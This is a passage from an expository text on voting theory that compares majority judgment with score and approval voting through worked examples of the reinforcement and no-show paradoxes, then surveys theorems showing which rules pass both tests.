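Felsenthal reproduces a larger example from a 2008 article written with Machover. In each of three regions, 101 voters grade candidates *x* and *y* on a four-grade scale. The table below replaces the original letter grades, of which A is the lowest, with the numbers 0 to 3. The last two columns show how many voters graded the candidate above and below the majority-grade.

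| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Majority-grade | Above | Below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*, region I | 21 | 31 | 48 | 1 | 1 | 49 | 21 |
| *y*, region I | 40 | 11 | 48 | 2 | 1 | 50 | 40 |
| *x*, region II | 1 | 46 | 14 | 40 | 2 | 40 | 47 |
| *y*, region II | 1 | 45 | 33 | 22 | 2 | 22 | 46 |
| *x*, region III | 0 | 40 | 20 | 41 | 2 | 41 | 40 |
| *y*, region III | 0 | 48 | 3 | 50 | 2 | 50 | 48 |
| *x*, all regions | 22 | 117 | 82 | 82 | 2 | 82 | 139 |
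| *y*, all regions | 41 | 104 | 84 | 74 | 2 | 74 | 145 |

The two candidates have equal majority-grades in each of the three regions and in the merged electorate, so the tie-break decides all four results. In regions I and III, the largest group is the 50 voters who graded *y* above the majority-grade, so *y* wins. In region II, the largest group is the 47 who graded *x* below the majority-grade, so *y* wins again. In the merged electorate, the largest group is the 145 who graded *y* below the majority-grade, so *x* wins. The margins are narrow, and the full procedure separates the candidates only after removing two grades from each list in regions I and III, seven in region II and thirteen in the merged electorate.

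Regions II and III are enough to produce the paradox by themselves. Each candidate has a majority-grade of 2 in both regions and in their union, so here the districts agree on the winner, *y*, at the same grade level. Candidate *y* wins Region II because *x* has one more grade below 2, and wins Region III because of its 50 top grades, even though it has eight more grades below 2 than *x* there. When the regions merge, grades below 2 decide the result, so those eight count against *y*. Of the 202 voters in the two regions, 94 grade *y* below 2 and 87 grade *x* below 2. The 94 is the largest count, so *x* wins.

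This example relies on majority judgment's own tie-break, so unlike the example on the 0–3 scale, it does not show that highest-median rules in general violate reinforcement.

### Whether reinforcement is essential

Smith's website gives the failure as a reason to prefer means to medians, on the grounds that a median rule is not "consistent with respect to partitioning into districts". District boundaries are usually administrative, and it seems wrong for the choice between A and B to depend on them.

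Majority judgment's result for the whole electorate does not depend on district boundaries, so that complaint needs qualifying. Officials can find the result by adding up each district's counts of Excellents, Goods and so on, without seeing the individual ballots. But they cannot infer the overall winner from the district winners, even when every district has the same one. This becomes a practical problem if someone can choose whether to pool the ballots. Suppose two selection panels meet separately and both pick A. A chair who prefers B could propose a joint count, and under majority judgment B might win it. Under score voting, the chair would gain nothing from a joint count, because A would win that too.

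Reinforcement does not constrain the overall result when districts elect different candidates. Under score voting, a candidate can win two districts by one point each, lose a third by ten, and so lose overall. A rule that satisfies reinforcement can therefore still give different results depending on whether officials count districts won or total points.

For a faithful rule, reinforcement implies separability, the principle that Laslier defends. Under such a rule, A and B tie when the only voter grades them equally, so by reinforcement, adding that voter to an electorate in which A leads must leave A in the lead. Anyone who accepts separability therefore has a reason to object to the reinforcement paradox, at least when one of the groups consists of such indifferent voters. The reason is weaker when voters in both districts prefer one candidate to the other, as they do in the examples above.

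Aubin and colleagues, however, argue that many results that look paradoxical on ranked ballots may not be drawbacks when voters grade the candidates, because grades carry more information. They include the reinforcement paradox in this claim, but their supporting examples concern the no-show paradox and the election of a candidate whom a majority likes less than a rival. They do not separately defend the outcome in which a candidate wins every district but loses when the districts' ballots are combined.

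The two-district example suggests how such a defence might go. Each candidate gets at least a 2 from a majority of voters in district 1, and neither does in district 2. This test separates the candidates only when the ballots are pooled, where B passes and A fails. In this sense, the pooled ballots contain information that neither district has on its own and that the names of the two district winners leave out.

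This fits Balinski and Laraki's purpose for their method. In *Judge* they replace a vote on the candidates with a vote on each candidate's final grade, and the ranking follows from the grades. On this view, district 1 reports a 3 for A and a 2 for B, district 2 reports a 1 for A and a 0 for B, and the union's grades of 1 for A and 2 for B are compatible with both reports. Majority judgment passes the grade version of reinforcement, which is the natural test of a grading method.

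The defence is less convincing when the voters have one post to fill. They then need to know which candidate is better, and both districts gave the same answer to that question. The pooled count also reveals no hidden support for B over A. If the columns in the example stand for individual voters, three of the five in each district grade A above B, and so do six of the ten in the union. Pooling changes the cut-off at which the rule compares the candidates without changing any voter's opinion of them.

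Treating reinforcement as essential would also rule out many voting rules besides majority judgment. Felsenthal gives examples of the paradox for several rules on ranked ballots, including plurality with a run-off and Coombs' method, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places. Approval voting and score voting avoid the paradox because they add up points, and theorems by John Smith, Peyton Young, and Balinski and Laraki show that, under some further conditions, only such rules do. Requiring reinforcement would therefore conflict with Balinski and Laraki's objection to adding grades, while supporters of score voting could require it without giving anything up.

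## Why a rule can pass one test and fail the other

When the late diners switched the result from restaurant A to restaurant B, majority judgment failed both participation and reinforcement. Under a faithful rule that satisfies independence of other candidates, every no-show paradox is also a reinforcement paradox. The reverse does not hold, because majority judgment on a three-grade scale can produce the reinforcement paradox but never the no-show paradox.

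### From the no-show paradox to the reinforcement paradox

Suppose an electorate elects A, but B wins when a new voter who grades A above B joins. By independence, deleting every candidate except A and B changes neither result, so two candidates are enough to test participation.

The rest takes three steps:

1. Treat the new voter as an electorate of one. By faithfulness it elects A, because the voter grades A above B.
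2. A now wins outright in *E* and in the electorate of one, so reinforcement requires A to win when the two merge.
3. The merged electorate elects B, so reinforcement fails.

In the restaurant example, the electorate of one is the second latecomer.

So a faithful rule that satisfies independence and passes reinforcement must also pass participation. Faithfulness is needed only in step 1. Independence is needed before that, because the new voter's favourite may be a third candidate, C. If C stayed in the table, the voter alone would elect C, so the two electorates would have no common winner and reinforcement would not apply.

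An artificial rule shows that this gap is real. Suppose there are three candidates and no voter grades two of them alike. Each ballot gives 3 points to its highest-graded candidate, 0 to the middle one and 2 to the lowest. The candidate with the most points wins, and total numerical grades decide the order of the other two. The rule is faithful because its ranking for a single voter matches that voter's grades, and its winners satisfy reinforcement because points add up across electorates. But suppose A leads B by one point, with C far behind, and a new voter joins who prefers C to A and A to B. That ballot gives B 2 points and A none, so B wins and the rule fails participation. This is possible because the rule lacks independence, since removing C would change the points that A and B receive.

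Brandt and colleagues point out a similar connection on ranked ballots. Suppose A is winning and more voters join. If A beats each rival by a majority among the new voters alone, A should still win. They remark that reinforcement applied this way "has the flavor of participation".

### Majority judgment with three grades

Balinski and Laraki's *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting* proves that majority judgment with three grades cannot produce the no-show paradox. Kemm gives a short proof of this theorem that depends on a simpler description of the rule.

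Call the grades Good, Neutral and Bad. The full procedure of majority judgment then amounts to this:

- A candidate with more Goods than Bads ranks ahead of any candidate without.
- Among candidates with more Goods than Bads, the one with more Goods ranks higher. If they have equally many, the one with fewer Bads does.
- Among the other candidates, the one with fewer Bads ranks higher. If they have equally many, the one with more Goods does.

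A candidate's sorted list has Goods at one end, Bads at the other and Neutrals in between, and the tie-break removes grades from the middle outwards. If the middle grade is Neutral and there are more Goods than Bads, the Goods reach closer to the middle, so the first grade other than Neutral to turn up is a Good. The more Goods there are, the sooner this happens. A Bad turns up first if there are more Bads, or if the numbers are equal, since majority judgment uses the lower of two middle grades. If the middle grade is already Good, the candidate with more Goods keeps that majority-grade for longer during the tie-break, and if it is Bad, the candidate with fewer Bads loses it sooner.

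Now add one grade to a candidate's list:

| New grade | Candidate with more Goods than Bads | Candidate without |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Moves up, with one more Good | Moves up, either into the higher group or, with the same number of Bads, on the tie-break |
| Neutral | No change | No change |
| Bad | Moves down, either into the lower group or, with the same number of Goods, on the tie-break | Moves down, with one more Bad |

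A Good always helps a candidate, a Bad always hurts, and a Neutral does nothing. A voter who prefers A to B can grade them in only three ways:

- Good for A and Neutral for B: A moves up and B stays put.
- Good for A and Bad for B: A moves up and B moves down.
- Neutral for A and Bad for B: A stays put and B moves down.

If A was ahead of B, A is still ahead in all three cases. Majority judgment satisfies independence, so testing two candidates is enough to prove the result for any number of candidates. The proof applies only to majority judgment's tie-break, so other highest-median rules need a separate check.

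The proof is easier with counts than with percentages. Balinski and Laraki state the three-grade rule in shares of the electorate, and an extra Neutral lowers a candidate's shares of both Goods and Bads. But it lowers them in the same proportion for every candidate and doesn't change the counts.

### Why a fourth grade brings the paradox back

A ballot can reverse the order of two candidates' medians against the voter's own preference only if it grades the candidates differently but on the same side of both medians. This requires at least four grades. If both grades lie above the leader's median, the scale must include those two grades, the leader's median and a lower median for the other candidate. If both lie below the other candidate's median, the scale must include those two grades and the two different medians. With three grades, a reversal could therefore only involve the tie-break,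 and the proof by counting rules that out too.

Kemm's example of a school outing uses all four grades. Twenty-one students choose between a high ropes course and a zoo:

| Number of students | High ropes course | Zoo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cool! | Nice |
| 10 | Ok | Help, no! |
| 1 | Ok | Nice |

The majority-grade is the eleventh from the top, which is Ok for the ropes course and Nice for the zoo. The zoo wins, although twenty of the twenty-one students prefer the ropes course. If one of the ten enthusiasts had stayed at home, the zoo would have had ten Nices and ten grades of "Help, no!". Its majority-grade would then be the lower middle grade, "Help, no!", and the ropes course would have won with its Ok. By voting, that enthusiast gets the zoo instead of the ropes course.

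Merging Nice and Ok into one middle grade removes the paradox. The ropes course then has ten Goods and no Bads, while the zoo has no Goods and ten Bads. Kemm gives the odd student out more extreme grades, Bad for the ropes course and Good for the zoo, and the ropes course still wins.

Kemm relies on the theorem when proposing a ballot for political elections. Voters mark the candidates they think would be good in one column and those they think would be OK in another. Candidates left unmarked get the lowest grade.

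### Reinforcement still fails on three grades

The reinforcement paradox can occur with three grades, as the earlier pair of five-voter districts showed. The next pair shows how a merger changes the way each candidate's Goods and Bads count. District 1 has seven voters and district 2 has three.

| | District 1 | District 2 | Both districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 Good, 3 Bad | 2 Neutral, 1 Bad | 4 Good, 2 Neutral, 4 Bad |
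| B | 3 Good, 4 Neutral | 1 Neutral, 2 Bad | 3 Good, 5 Neutral, 2 Bad |
| A's majority-grade | Good | Neutral | Neutral |
| B's majority-grade | Neutral | Bad | Neutral |
| Winner | A | A | B |

A wins both districts on the majority-grade alone. In the union both candidates have a majority-grade of Neutral, so the tie-break decides:

| Neutrals removed from each list | A's remaining grades | A's majority-grade | B's remaining grades | B's majority-grade |
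|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 Good, 2 Neutral, 4 Bad | Neutral | 3 Good, 5 Neutral, 2 Bad | Neutral |
| One | 4 Good, 1 Neutral, 4 Bad | Neutral | 3 Good, 4 Neutral, 2 Bad | Neutral |
| Two | 4 Good, 4 Bad | Bad | 3 Good, 3 Neutral, 2 Bad | Neutral |

With eight grades left, the majority-grade is the fifth from the top, which is Bad for A and Neutral for B, so B wins. The shortcut based on the largest share could not have broken the tie, because 40% of the voters graded A above Neutral and 40% graded A below it.

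In district 1, A has four Goods and three Bads, so the rule ranks A by its Goods. District 2 adds one Bad and no Goods, so in the union A has four of each, and the rule ranks A by its Bads. In district 2, the rule ranks B by its two Bads, but in the union B's three Goods outnumber its Bads, so the rule ranks B by its Goods.

Kemm suggests that reinforcement holds as long as the winner does not cross this line. The suggested condition is that A wins both districts with more Goods than Bads in each, or wins both with more Bads than Goods in each. The second half is correct. If A wins a district with more Bads than Goods, no rival there has more Goods than Bads either, so the rule ranks everyone by Bads in both districts and in the union, and Bads add up. The first half is wrong, as two small districts show:

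| | District 1 | District 2 | Both districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 Good, 1 Neutral | 1 Good, 3 Neutral | 3 Good, 4 Neutral |
| B | 2 Good, 1 Bad | 2 Good, 2 Bad | 4 Good, 3 Bad |
| Winner | A | A | B |

A has more Goods than Bads in both districts and in their union. In district 1, A and B have the same number of Goods, and A wins the tie-break because it has fewer Bads. In district 2, B's two Goods do not outnumber its two Bads, so B falls into the lower group. When the districts merge, B has more Goods than Bads, so its two Goods from district 2 now count towards its score. Kemm's proof does not account for this, because it relies on the assumption that B's Goods from a district where they did not outnumber its Bads cannot add to B's score in the union.

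The three-grade rule is also a counterexample to Balinski's claim that only point-summing methods can satisfy independence and avoid the no-show paradox. Laraki repeats the claim for rules that also meet conditions set out by Kenneth May, but says elsewhere in the same article that majority judgment meets those conditions. With three grades, majority judgment also avoids the no-show paradox, but it cannot be a point-summing method because it fails reinforcement, which every point-summing method passes. The claim therefore needs further conditions, at least on a three-grade scale.

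### The indifferent voter

Participation and reinforcement differ when voters give two candidates the same grade. Participation doesn't limit how those voters' ballots affect the order of the two candidates. Under a faithful rule, however, reinforcement implies separability, which does limit that effect.

Majority judgment with three grades fails separability. In district 1 of the first example, seven voters give A four Goods and three Bads, and give B three Goods and four Neutrals. If a newcomer grades both Bad, A has as many Bads as Goods while B still has more Goods than Bads, so the winner changes from A to B. This is not a no-show paradox, because the newcomer expressed no preference between A and B.

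If a rule satisfies independence, treats all candidates alike and produces transitive rankings, separability also guarantees reinforcement. Suppose A beats B in each of two districts. To compare them when the districts are combined, we can add a third candidate, C, with B's grades in district 1 and A's grades in district 2.

1. In district 1, C's grades are the same as B's, so A beats C there. Every voter in district 2 grades A and C equally, so by separability A still beats C when they join.
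2. In district 2, C's grades are the same as A's, so C beats B there. Every voter in district 1 grades C and B equally, so C still beats B when they join.
3. In the union A therefore beats C and C beats B, and by transitivity A beats B. By independence, removing C does not change this.

The same argument works with ties, so among faithful rules of this kind, reinforcement and separability are equivalent, and participation is a weaker requirement. Such a rule can pass participation and fail reinforcement only if a ballot that rates two candidates equally can change their order.

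The three-grade theorem is of limited value because equal grades can hide a small preference. The newcomer who graded both candidates Bad may still slightly prefer A to B. If so, voting gives the newcomer the worse of the two, as in a no-show paradox, but the definition does not count this case because the ballot does not show the preference. A shorter scale makes such cases more common. Score voting and approval voting satisfy separability, so they prevent these cases too.

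### Reinforcement without participation

A rule that is not faithful can do the opposite, passing reinforcement but failing the no-show test. For example, a rule could give 0 points for Poor, 2 for Fair, 1 for Good and 3 for Excellent, so that Fair is worth more than Good. It still elects the candidate with the highest total, so it passes reinforcement.

The rule fails participation. Suppose a single voter grades A Excellent and B Fair, so that A wins by 3 points to 2. Two newcomers then grade A Good and B Fair, each adding 1 point to A's total and 2 to B's. B now wins by 6 to 5, although both newcomers prefer A. The candidates are tied at 4 points each after the first newcomer's ballot, so whichever way the tie is broken, one of the two newcomers changes the winner from A to B.

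The proof of the one-way link fails here at its first step. Either newcomer alone would elect B, but the original voter alone would not, so reinforcement does not apply.

The rule's point values are unusual only for the middle grades. The top grade is worth 3 points and no other grade is worth more, so a voter who gives A the top grade can never make A lose by voting. The rule therefore passes the narrow version of positive involvement, although it fails participation.

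A point-summing method does not have to be faithful to satisfy participation. It satisfies participation as long as a higher grade is never worth fewer points than a lower one. If Fair and Good were both worth 1 point, the rule would not be faithful, because a lone voter who graded A Good and B Fair would produce a tie. But no voter could get a worse result by voting than by abstaining.

### The same split on ranked ballots

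Ranked ballots also allow a rule to pass participation and fail reinforcement, but for a different reason. Maximin elects the candidate whose worst result in head-to-head majority contests is best, so a candidate who beats every rival always wins. Moulin proved in 1988 that maximin satisfies participation when there are three candidates and ties are broken in a fixed order. Brandt and colleagues consider three-candidate rules that always elect a candidate who beats every rival, and whose result does not change when every ballot is duplicated. They show that, of these rules, only maximin and those that choose from among its winners avoid the no-show paradox.

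All such rules fail reinforcement, however. Brandt and colleagues give a proof with nine voters, which they credit to Keyvan Kardel. The first group has six voters, two with each of the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. The second group has three voters, two with the order A, C, B and one with C, A, B. Their head-to-head results are:

| | First group | Second group | All nine voters |
|---|---|---|---|
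| A against B | 4–2 | 3–0 | 7–2 |
| B against C | 4–2 | 0–3 | 4–5 |
| C against A | 4–2 | 1–2 | 5–4 |

In the first group, every candidate loses one contest by 4 to 2, so maximin gives a three-way tie. In the second group, A beats both rivals and wins. Reinforcement therefore requires A to win among all nine voters, but C beats both rivals in the combined group and wins instead. The same argument covers every rule that always elects a candidate who beats all rivals. Any such rule must elect someone in the first group, and because that group is symmetrical, we can call that candidate A and choose the second group to match.

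No voter in this example has reason to regret voting. Suppose the tie-break favours A, and the second group joins one voter at a time. A still wins after the two voters with the order A, C, B have joined. The winner changes to C only when the last voter, who prefers C to A, joins. The second group as a whole elects A, and reinforcement treats that choice as if it were unanimous, even though the last voter disagrees with it.

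Using a computer search, Brandt and colleagues found that eight voters, rather than nine, are enough to force a reinforcement paradox under every such rule. With seven voters, a specially built version of maximin avoids the paradox. If the rule must also treat all voters equally and all candidates equally, five voters are enough to force it.

Kemeny's rule passes the ranking version of reinforcement but fails the winner version. With three candidates, it selects the same winners as maximin, so it also satisfies participation. With four or more, Moulin's theorem applies, and Kemeny's rule has the no-show paradox even though it is faithful and passes the ranking version. On rated ballots, a faithful rule that satisfies independence cannot pass the ranking version and still have the no-show paradox, because any such paradox would reduce to two candidates and violate the ranking version as well.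 Kemeny's rule lacks independence because a third candidate can change the order of the other two.

The table below gives an example of each combination, using the winner version of reinforcement. Borda's rule (first row) gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below them on each ballot. Majority judgment appears in three rows because with two grades it is the same as approval voting.

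| Participation | Reinforcement | Example on rated ballots | Example on ranked ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Score voting; approval voting, or majority judgment with two grades | Borda's rule |
| Passes | Fails | Majority judgment with three grades | Maximin and Kemeny's rule with three candidates |
| Fails | Passes | 0, 2, 1 and 3 points for four ascending grades | 3, 0 and 2 points for first, second and third place |
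| Fails | Fails | Majority judgment with four or more grades | Maximin and Kemeny's rule with four or more candidates |

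## Which rules pass both tests

Score voting and approval voting pass both tests, and the proof takes only a few lines. The converse, that a rule must add up points to pass, is harder to prove. Several theorems establish it under further conditions, but the result depends heavily on which conditions are assumed.

### Why totals pass

Suppose every voter grades every candidate, and let *T*(X) be candidate X's total before an extra voter joins. If A wins without that voter and B wins with them, then

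*T*(A) ≥ *T*(B) and *T*(B) + *g*(B) ≥ *T*(A) + *g*(A).

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the totals leaves *g*(B) ≥ *g*(A), which is the definition of participation. This result holds no matter how the rule breaks ties.

Under approval voting, a sincere voter who prefers A to B may approve both, giving them equal grades. By the inequalities, the win can then pass from A to B only if the two were tied both before and after the voter joined. If the rule always breaks ties in the same order, it picks the same candidate both times.

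For reinforcement, suppose X wins in both *E* and *F*. No other candidate has a higher total than X in either electorate, so none has a higher total in the union. A candidate Y can tie with X in the union only by tying with X in both electorates, so Y also wins in both. The winners in the union are therefore exactly the candidates who win in both electorates.

The same proofs work for any point-summing method in which a higher grade earns more points. If the rule compares means, the proofs also require complete ballots, because blank grades can give the candidates' means different denominators.

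### Smith's and Young's theorems for ranked ballots

On ranked ballots, a scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each place, as Borda's rule does. In 1975, Peyton Young proved that a rule for choosing winners must be a scoring rule if it treats all voters alike, treats all candidates alike and satisfies reinforcement. It may also use a second scoring rule to break ties left by the first, a third to break the remaining ties, and so on. Adding a continuity condition rules out these extra tie-breaking rules. John Smith had proved a similar theorem for complete rankings in 1973, in which the Archimedean property rules them out.

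The idea behind both is geometric. With three candidates there are six possible orders, so six numbers describe an electorate, one for how many voters hold each order. Merging two electorates adds their numbers. If A wins at two points in this six-dimensional space, then by reinforcement A also wins at their sum, so the region where A wins is convex, with no dents, as are the regions for B and C. Convex regions that fill the space between them must meet along flat boundaries, and the equation of a flat boundary is a weighted sum of the six numbers. Because the rule treats all candidates alike, the weights correspond to points awarded for each place in a voter's order.

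*Consistent ranking* uses a single result to derive variants of Smith's theorem and of Young's 1988 characterisation of Kemeny's rule, which passes the ranking version of reinforcement.

### The theorem for graded ballots

Balinski and Laraki state in *Judge* that the only join-consistent methods in their graded model, meaning those that satisfy reinforcement, are the point-summing methods. They cite their 2011 book, *Majority Judgment*, for the theorem. On its own, that statement is too strong, because a rule called threshold aggregation satisfies reinforcement but is not a point-summing method.

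*Voting with Evaluations* (Macé 2015) describes threshold aggregation and mentions an argument that it resembles how journal editors treat referees' reports. The rule compares the candidates' worst grades first, then their second-worst, and so on. On a scale of Good, Neutral and Bad, the candidate with the fewest Bads wins, and the number of Neutrals decides between candidates with equally many Bads. These counts add up across districts, so a candidate who is ahead in two districts is ahead in their union. Although the rule uses only the order of the grades, it is also faithful and independent of other candidates, so it passes participation too.

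Points can match the rule when the size of the electorate is known. With *n* voters, Macé gives the lowest grade 1/*n* points, the next 1/*n* + 1/*n*², the next 1/*n* + 1/*n*² + 1/*n*³, and so on. Each step up the scale is worth so much less than the one below it that no number of high grades can make up for one extra low grade. But the points depend on *n*, and no single set works for electorates of every size.

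The Archimedean property excludes threshold aggregation. It requires that if A wins outright in an electorate *E*, then adding enough copies of *E* to any other electorate *F* makes A win. Suppose one voter grades A Good and B Neutral, and another grades A Bad and B Neutral. The first voter alone elects A. But even if a million voters with the first voter's grades join the second, B wins, because A has one Bad and B has none.

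With this condition added, the theorem for a finite scale applies to any rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, gives transitive rankings, and satisfies independence of other candidates, reinforcement and the Archimedean property. Any such rule is a point-summing method, with the same points for every electorate. If the rule is also faithful, higher grades earn more points.

A proof can follow the same geometric route as for ranked ballots:

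1. *Common grades cancel.* Independence means that only the two candidates' lists of grades matter, and candidates with identical lists tie. By reinforcement, merging an electorate with one in which A and B tie does not change their order. Grades that appear on both lists can therefore be struck out. Four Goods and three Bads against three Goods and four Neutrals becomes one Good and three Bads against four Neutrals.
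2. *The remaining differences add up.* For each grade, count how many more times A received it than B. Merging electorates adds these differences, so the differences at which A wins form a region without dents. Exchanging the candidates' names reverses every sign, so B's region is the mirror image of A's. A flat boundary separates the two, and the weights in its equation are the points.
3. *Only ties lie on the boundary.* Suppose A won at some electorate on the boundary. Copies of that electorate would stay on the boundary, so merging them with one electorate from B's side would always give a result on B's side. This would violate the Archimedean property.

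On a three-grade scale where Good is worth 1 point and Bad is worth 0, one can find the value of Neutral by experiment. The experimenter gives one candidate only Neutrals and the other a mixture of Goods and Bads, then varies the mixture until the two tie. If they tie when 60% of the second candidate's grades are Good, a Neutral is worth 0.6 points. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern measured utility similarly, by finding the gamble between the best and worst outcomes that a person considers as good as some outcome in between.

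### Starting from participation

Accounts of the 2011 book also attribute to it the result that any method satisfying participation and either the Archimedean property or a continuity condition is a point-summing method. Balinski and Laraki call the Archimedean property "respect for large electorates".

Majority judgment with three grades passes participation and does not add up points, but it is not a counterexample because it lacks the Archimedean property. Suppose two voters both grade A Neutral, but one grades B Good and the other grades B Bad. B's majority-grade is the lower of its two grades, Bad, so A wins. If a third voter grades A Neutral and B Good, B has two Goods out of three and wins. B still wins with any number *k* of copies of the original pair plus the third voter, because B has *k* + 1 Goods and *k* Bads, which makes its majority-grade Good, while A's is Neutral.

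The same example shows why no assignment of points to the ratings can reproduce the rule. Again let Good be worth 1 and Bad 0. Since A wins among the original two voters, two Neutrals must be worth more than one Good, so a Neutral must be worth more than 1/2. Since B wins after the third voter joins, a Neutral must also be worth less than (*k* + 1)/(2*k* + 1) for every *k*. That fraction is 2/3 for one copy and 51/101 for fifty, and it approaches 1/2 as *k* grows, so no value meets both requirements.

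Failing the Archimedean property is only part of the explanation. On the same three grades, suppose a candidate's score is the square of its number of Goods minus the square of its number of Bads, and the highest score wins. A new Good always raises the score, a new Bad always lowers it, and a Neutral does not change it. A voter who prefers A to B therefore cannot put B ahead by voting, for the same reason as under majority judgment with three grades. The rule also has the Archimedean property, because with *k* copies of an electorate, A's lead is multiplied by *k*², while the effect of merging in one other electorate grows only in proportion to *k*.

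But this is not a point-summing method:

| | A's grades | A's score | B's grades | B's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five voters | 3 Good, 2 Bad | 9 − 4 = 5 | 2 Good, 3 Neutral | 4 − 0 = 4 | A |
| With a sixth who grades both Bad | 3 Good, 3 Bad | 9 − 9 = 0 | 2 Good, 3 Neutral, 1 Bad | 4 − 1 = 3 | B |

Under a point-summing method, the sixth voter's equal grades could not have reversed the order.

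The reported result is false if participation protects only voters who grade A strictly above B. Adding separability makes it true, because separability implies reinforcement under the conditions already listed, and reinforcement together with the Archimedean property implies that the rule is a points rule. Majority judgment with three grades satisfies neither separability nor the Archimedean property.

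The continuity version needs a scale without gaps, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1. Suppose A is ahead, a voter who gives both candidates 0.5 joins, and B takes the lead. If the rule is continuous, B still leads when that voter gives A very slightly more than 0.5. The voter now prefers A, but joining has put B ahead, so participation fails. If a higher grade always helps a candidate, a similar argument covers ties, so participation implies separability on such a scale. A scale of three words has no grade very slightly above Neutral, so continuity adds no restriction there. Majority judgment with three grades can therefore satisfy continuity without summing points.

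### Macé's and Pivato's characterisations

Macé starts from separability and keeps the electorate fixed, so that neither participation nor reinforcement can even be stated. Voters give grades between 0 and 1, and there are at least three of them. Macé proves that four conditions together hold exactly for rules that convert each grade into a value and compare the totals:

- Anonymity: exchanging the names of voters does not affect the ranking.
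- Strong Pareto: a candidate whose grades are at least as high from every voter, and higher from one, ranks ahead.
- Continuity: small changes in grades cannot cause a jump in the ranking.
- Separability: if some voters grade two candidates alike, the level of that common grade does not affect the candidates' order.

The same continuous, increasing function converts every voter's grades into values. No three of the four conditions imply the fourth. Majority judgment fails separability, and threshold aggregation on this continuous scale fails continuity.

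This theorem completes the argument from participation on a continuous scale. Participation and continuity imply separability, which in turn implies that the rule ranks candidates by totals. Since adding an indifferent voter doesn't change the order of the candidates, the values that work for one size of electorate must also work when there is one more voter.

In *Variable-population voting rules*, Pivato (2013), by contrast, assumes almost nothing about the ballots. A vote can be a ranking, a set of grades or any other signal. Pivato shows that reinforcement holds exactly for a class called balance rules. A balance rule that also satisfies a form of neutrality, meaning equal treatment of the candidates, must be a scoring rule, in which each vote gives every candidate a score and the highest total wins. An earlier version with the same title (Pivato 2011) describes this as a generalisation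 of a theorem Roger Myerson published in 1995.

The scores in Pivato's theorem can belong to any ordered system in which addition works as usual, including pairs of numbers compared by their first entries and, if those are equal, by their second. With such pairs, the theorem also covers threshold aggregation. On three grades, a Bad scores (−1, 0), a Neutral (0, −1) and a Good (0, 0), and the candidate with the highest sum is the threshold aggregation winner for an electorate of any size. If the Archimedean property is not required, a rule that satisfies reinforcement therefore still adds up scores, but it may use several totals, each breaking ties in the ones before it.

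Some of Pivato's scoring rules also fail to be point-summing methods for a simpler reason. They violate independence of other candidates, the condition that makes the points a candidate gets from a voter depend only on that candidate's grade and not on the whole ballot. One such rule rescales every ballot so that the voter's favourite gets 1 and their least favourite gets 0, then adds up the results. Rescaling keeps each voter's order, so the proofs for totals still apply and the rule passes both tests. A voter who grades A, B and C at 10, 8 and 0 contributes 1, 0.8 and 0, but if C withdraws, the same voter contributes 1 to A and 0 to B.

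In *Formal utilitarianism and range voting* (2014), Pivato shows that score voting on the scale from 0 to 1 is the only rule that meets six conditions. He again uses anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement, along with "overwhelming majority", Myerson's name for a condition like the Archimedean property. He adds two conditions, that the rule allows no "minority overrides" and that it is maximally expressive. A minority override occurs when a voter can dictate the result by giving a favourite an enormous number, and an upper limit on grades prevents this.

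*Marcus Pivato's characterization of range voting*, a page on Warren Smith's website, defines one voting method as at least as expressive as another if it allows every ballot the other allows and gives the same results when voters use only those shared ballots. Approval voting, for example, is score voting in which everyone uses only 0 and 1, and Borda's rule is score voting in which everyone spaces the candidates evenly from 0 to 1. Maximal expressiveness therefore favours score voting with all the grades between 0 and 1. This is a reason to prefer a richer ballot, but it adds no protection against the paradoxes, which approval voting already avoids.

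### Which points to assign

The two tests cannot help in choosing the points, but that choice can decide the winner, as it did between students B and C in the fellowship jury example.

For a finite scale, Macé proposes an axiom called Compensation, under which a rise in one voter's grade for a candidate can offset a fall in another voter's grade for the same candidate. This leads to evenly spaced points, with 1 for the lowest grade, 2 for the next, and so on. The result extends an earlier characterisation of the three-grade case. For the jury, it supports awarding 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. If an Excellent were worth 6 points instead, a step up from Very Good would gain three points while a step down to Good would lose only one. But the axiom comes close to assuming its conclusion, because anyone who thinks the step from Very Good to Excellent is bigger than the others has no reason to accept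 it.

Balinski and Laraki think points should be based on evidence about how hard each grade is to earn, and they use Denmark's school grades as an example. The five passing grades are worth 2, 4, 7, 10 and 12, and are meant to go to 10%, 25%, 30%, 25% and 10% of passing students. If one rounds every number between 2 and 12 to the nearest grade, the five grades cover exactly those shares of the range, so equal distances on the scale contain equal shares of students. This is their test for an interval scale, on which sums and averages make sense.

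They then show that the construction is fragile. If the shares were 10%, 19%, 42%, 19% and 10% instead, no set of five numbers would pass the test. Other distributions allow several sets that are not equivalent. Balinski and Laraki conclude that one should avoid adding or averaging grades. Their simpler objection for elections is that one voter's 71 out of 100 may mean something quite different from another's.

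*"Measurement theory" and its mis-application to attack Range Voting*, also on Smith's website, disputes the use of measurement theory here. It argues that psychologist S. S. Stevens's standard classification of scales is incomplete and adds a "range" scale for which weighted and unweighted means are legitimate.

The theorems suggest a different reply to the charge that sums are meaningless. In the experiment with Goods, Neutrals and Bads, the points come from the rule's own results, not from any measurement of what voters mean by the words. A point system is in this sense a set of exchange rates between grades, which a society or a jury can adopt as part of its rules without claiming that the rates are true. This does not help anyone choose the rates, and people who would gain from different rates will probably argue for them.

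Using only the order of the grades, and not their numerical values, also has a drawback. Balinski and Laraki cite a theorem that a rule must compare candidates' sorted grades one position at a time, in a fixed sequence, if stretching or squeezing the scale must never change a ranking and raising a candidate's grade must always help. Majority judgment starts from the middle grade, and threshold aggregation starts from the lowest. Threshold aggregation passes both tests, so a rule can avoid both paradoxes without using numerical values. But it allows one hostile voter to defeat a candidate, however large the electorate.

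### Exaggerated grades

Balinski and Laraki's other objection to point-summing methods is that they are "highly manipulable". They return to the 2001 skating competition, where judge 2 would have liked the final order to be Eldredge, Li, Honda, Weiss, Savoie, Tamura. By changing six marks, that judge could have produced exactly this order by average:

| Skater | Judge 2's mark | Average | Exaggerated mark | New average |
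|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd Eldredge | 11.6 | 11.42 | 12.0 | 11.47 |
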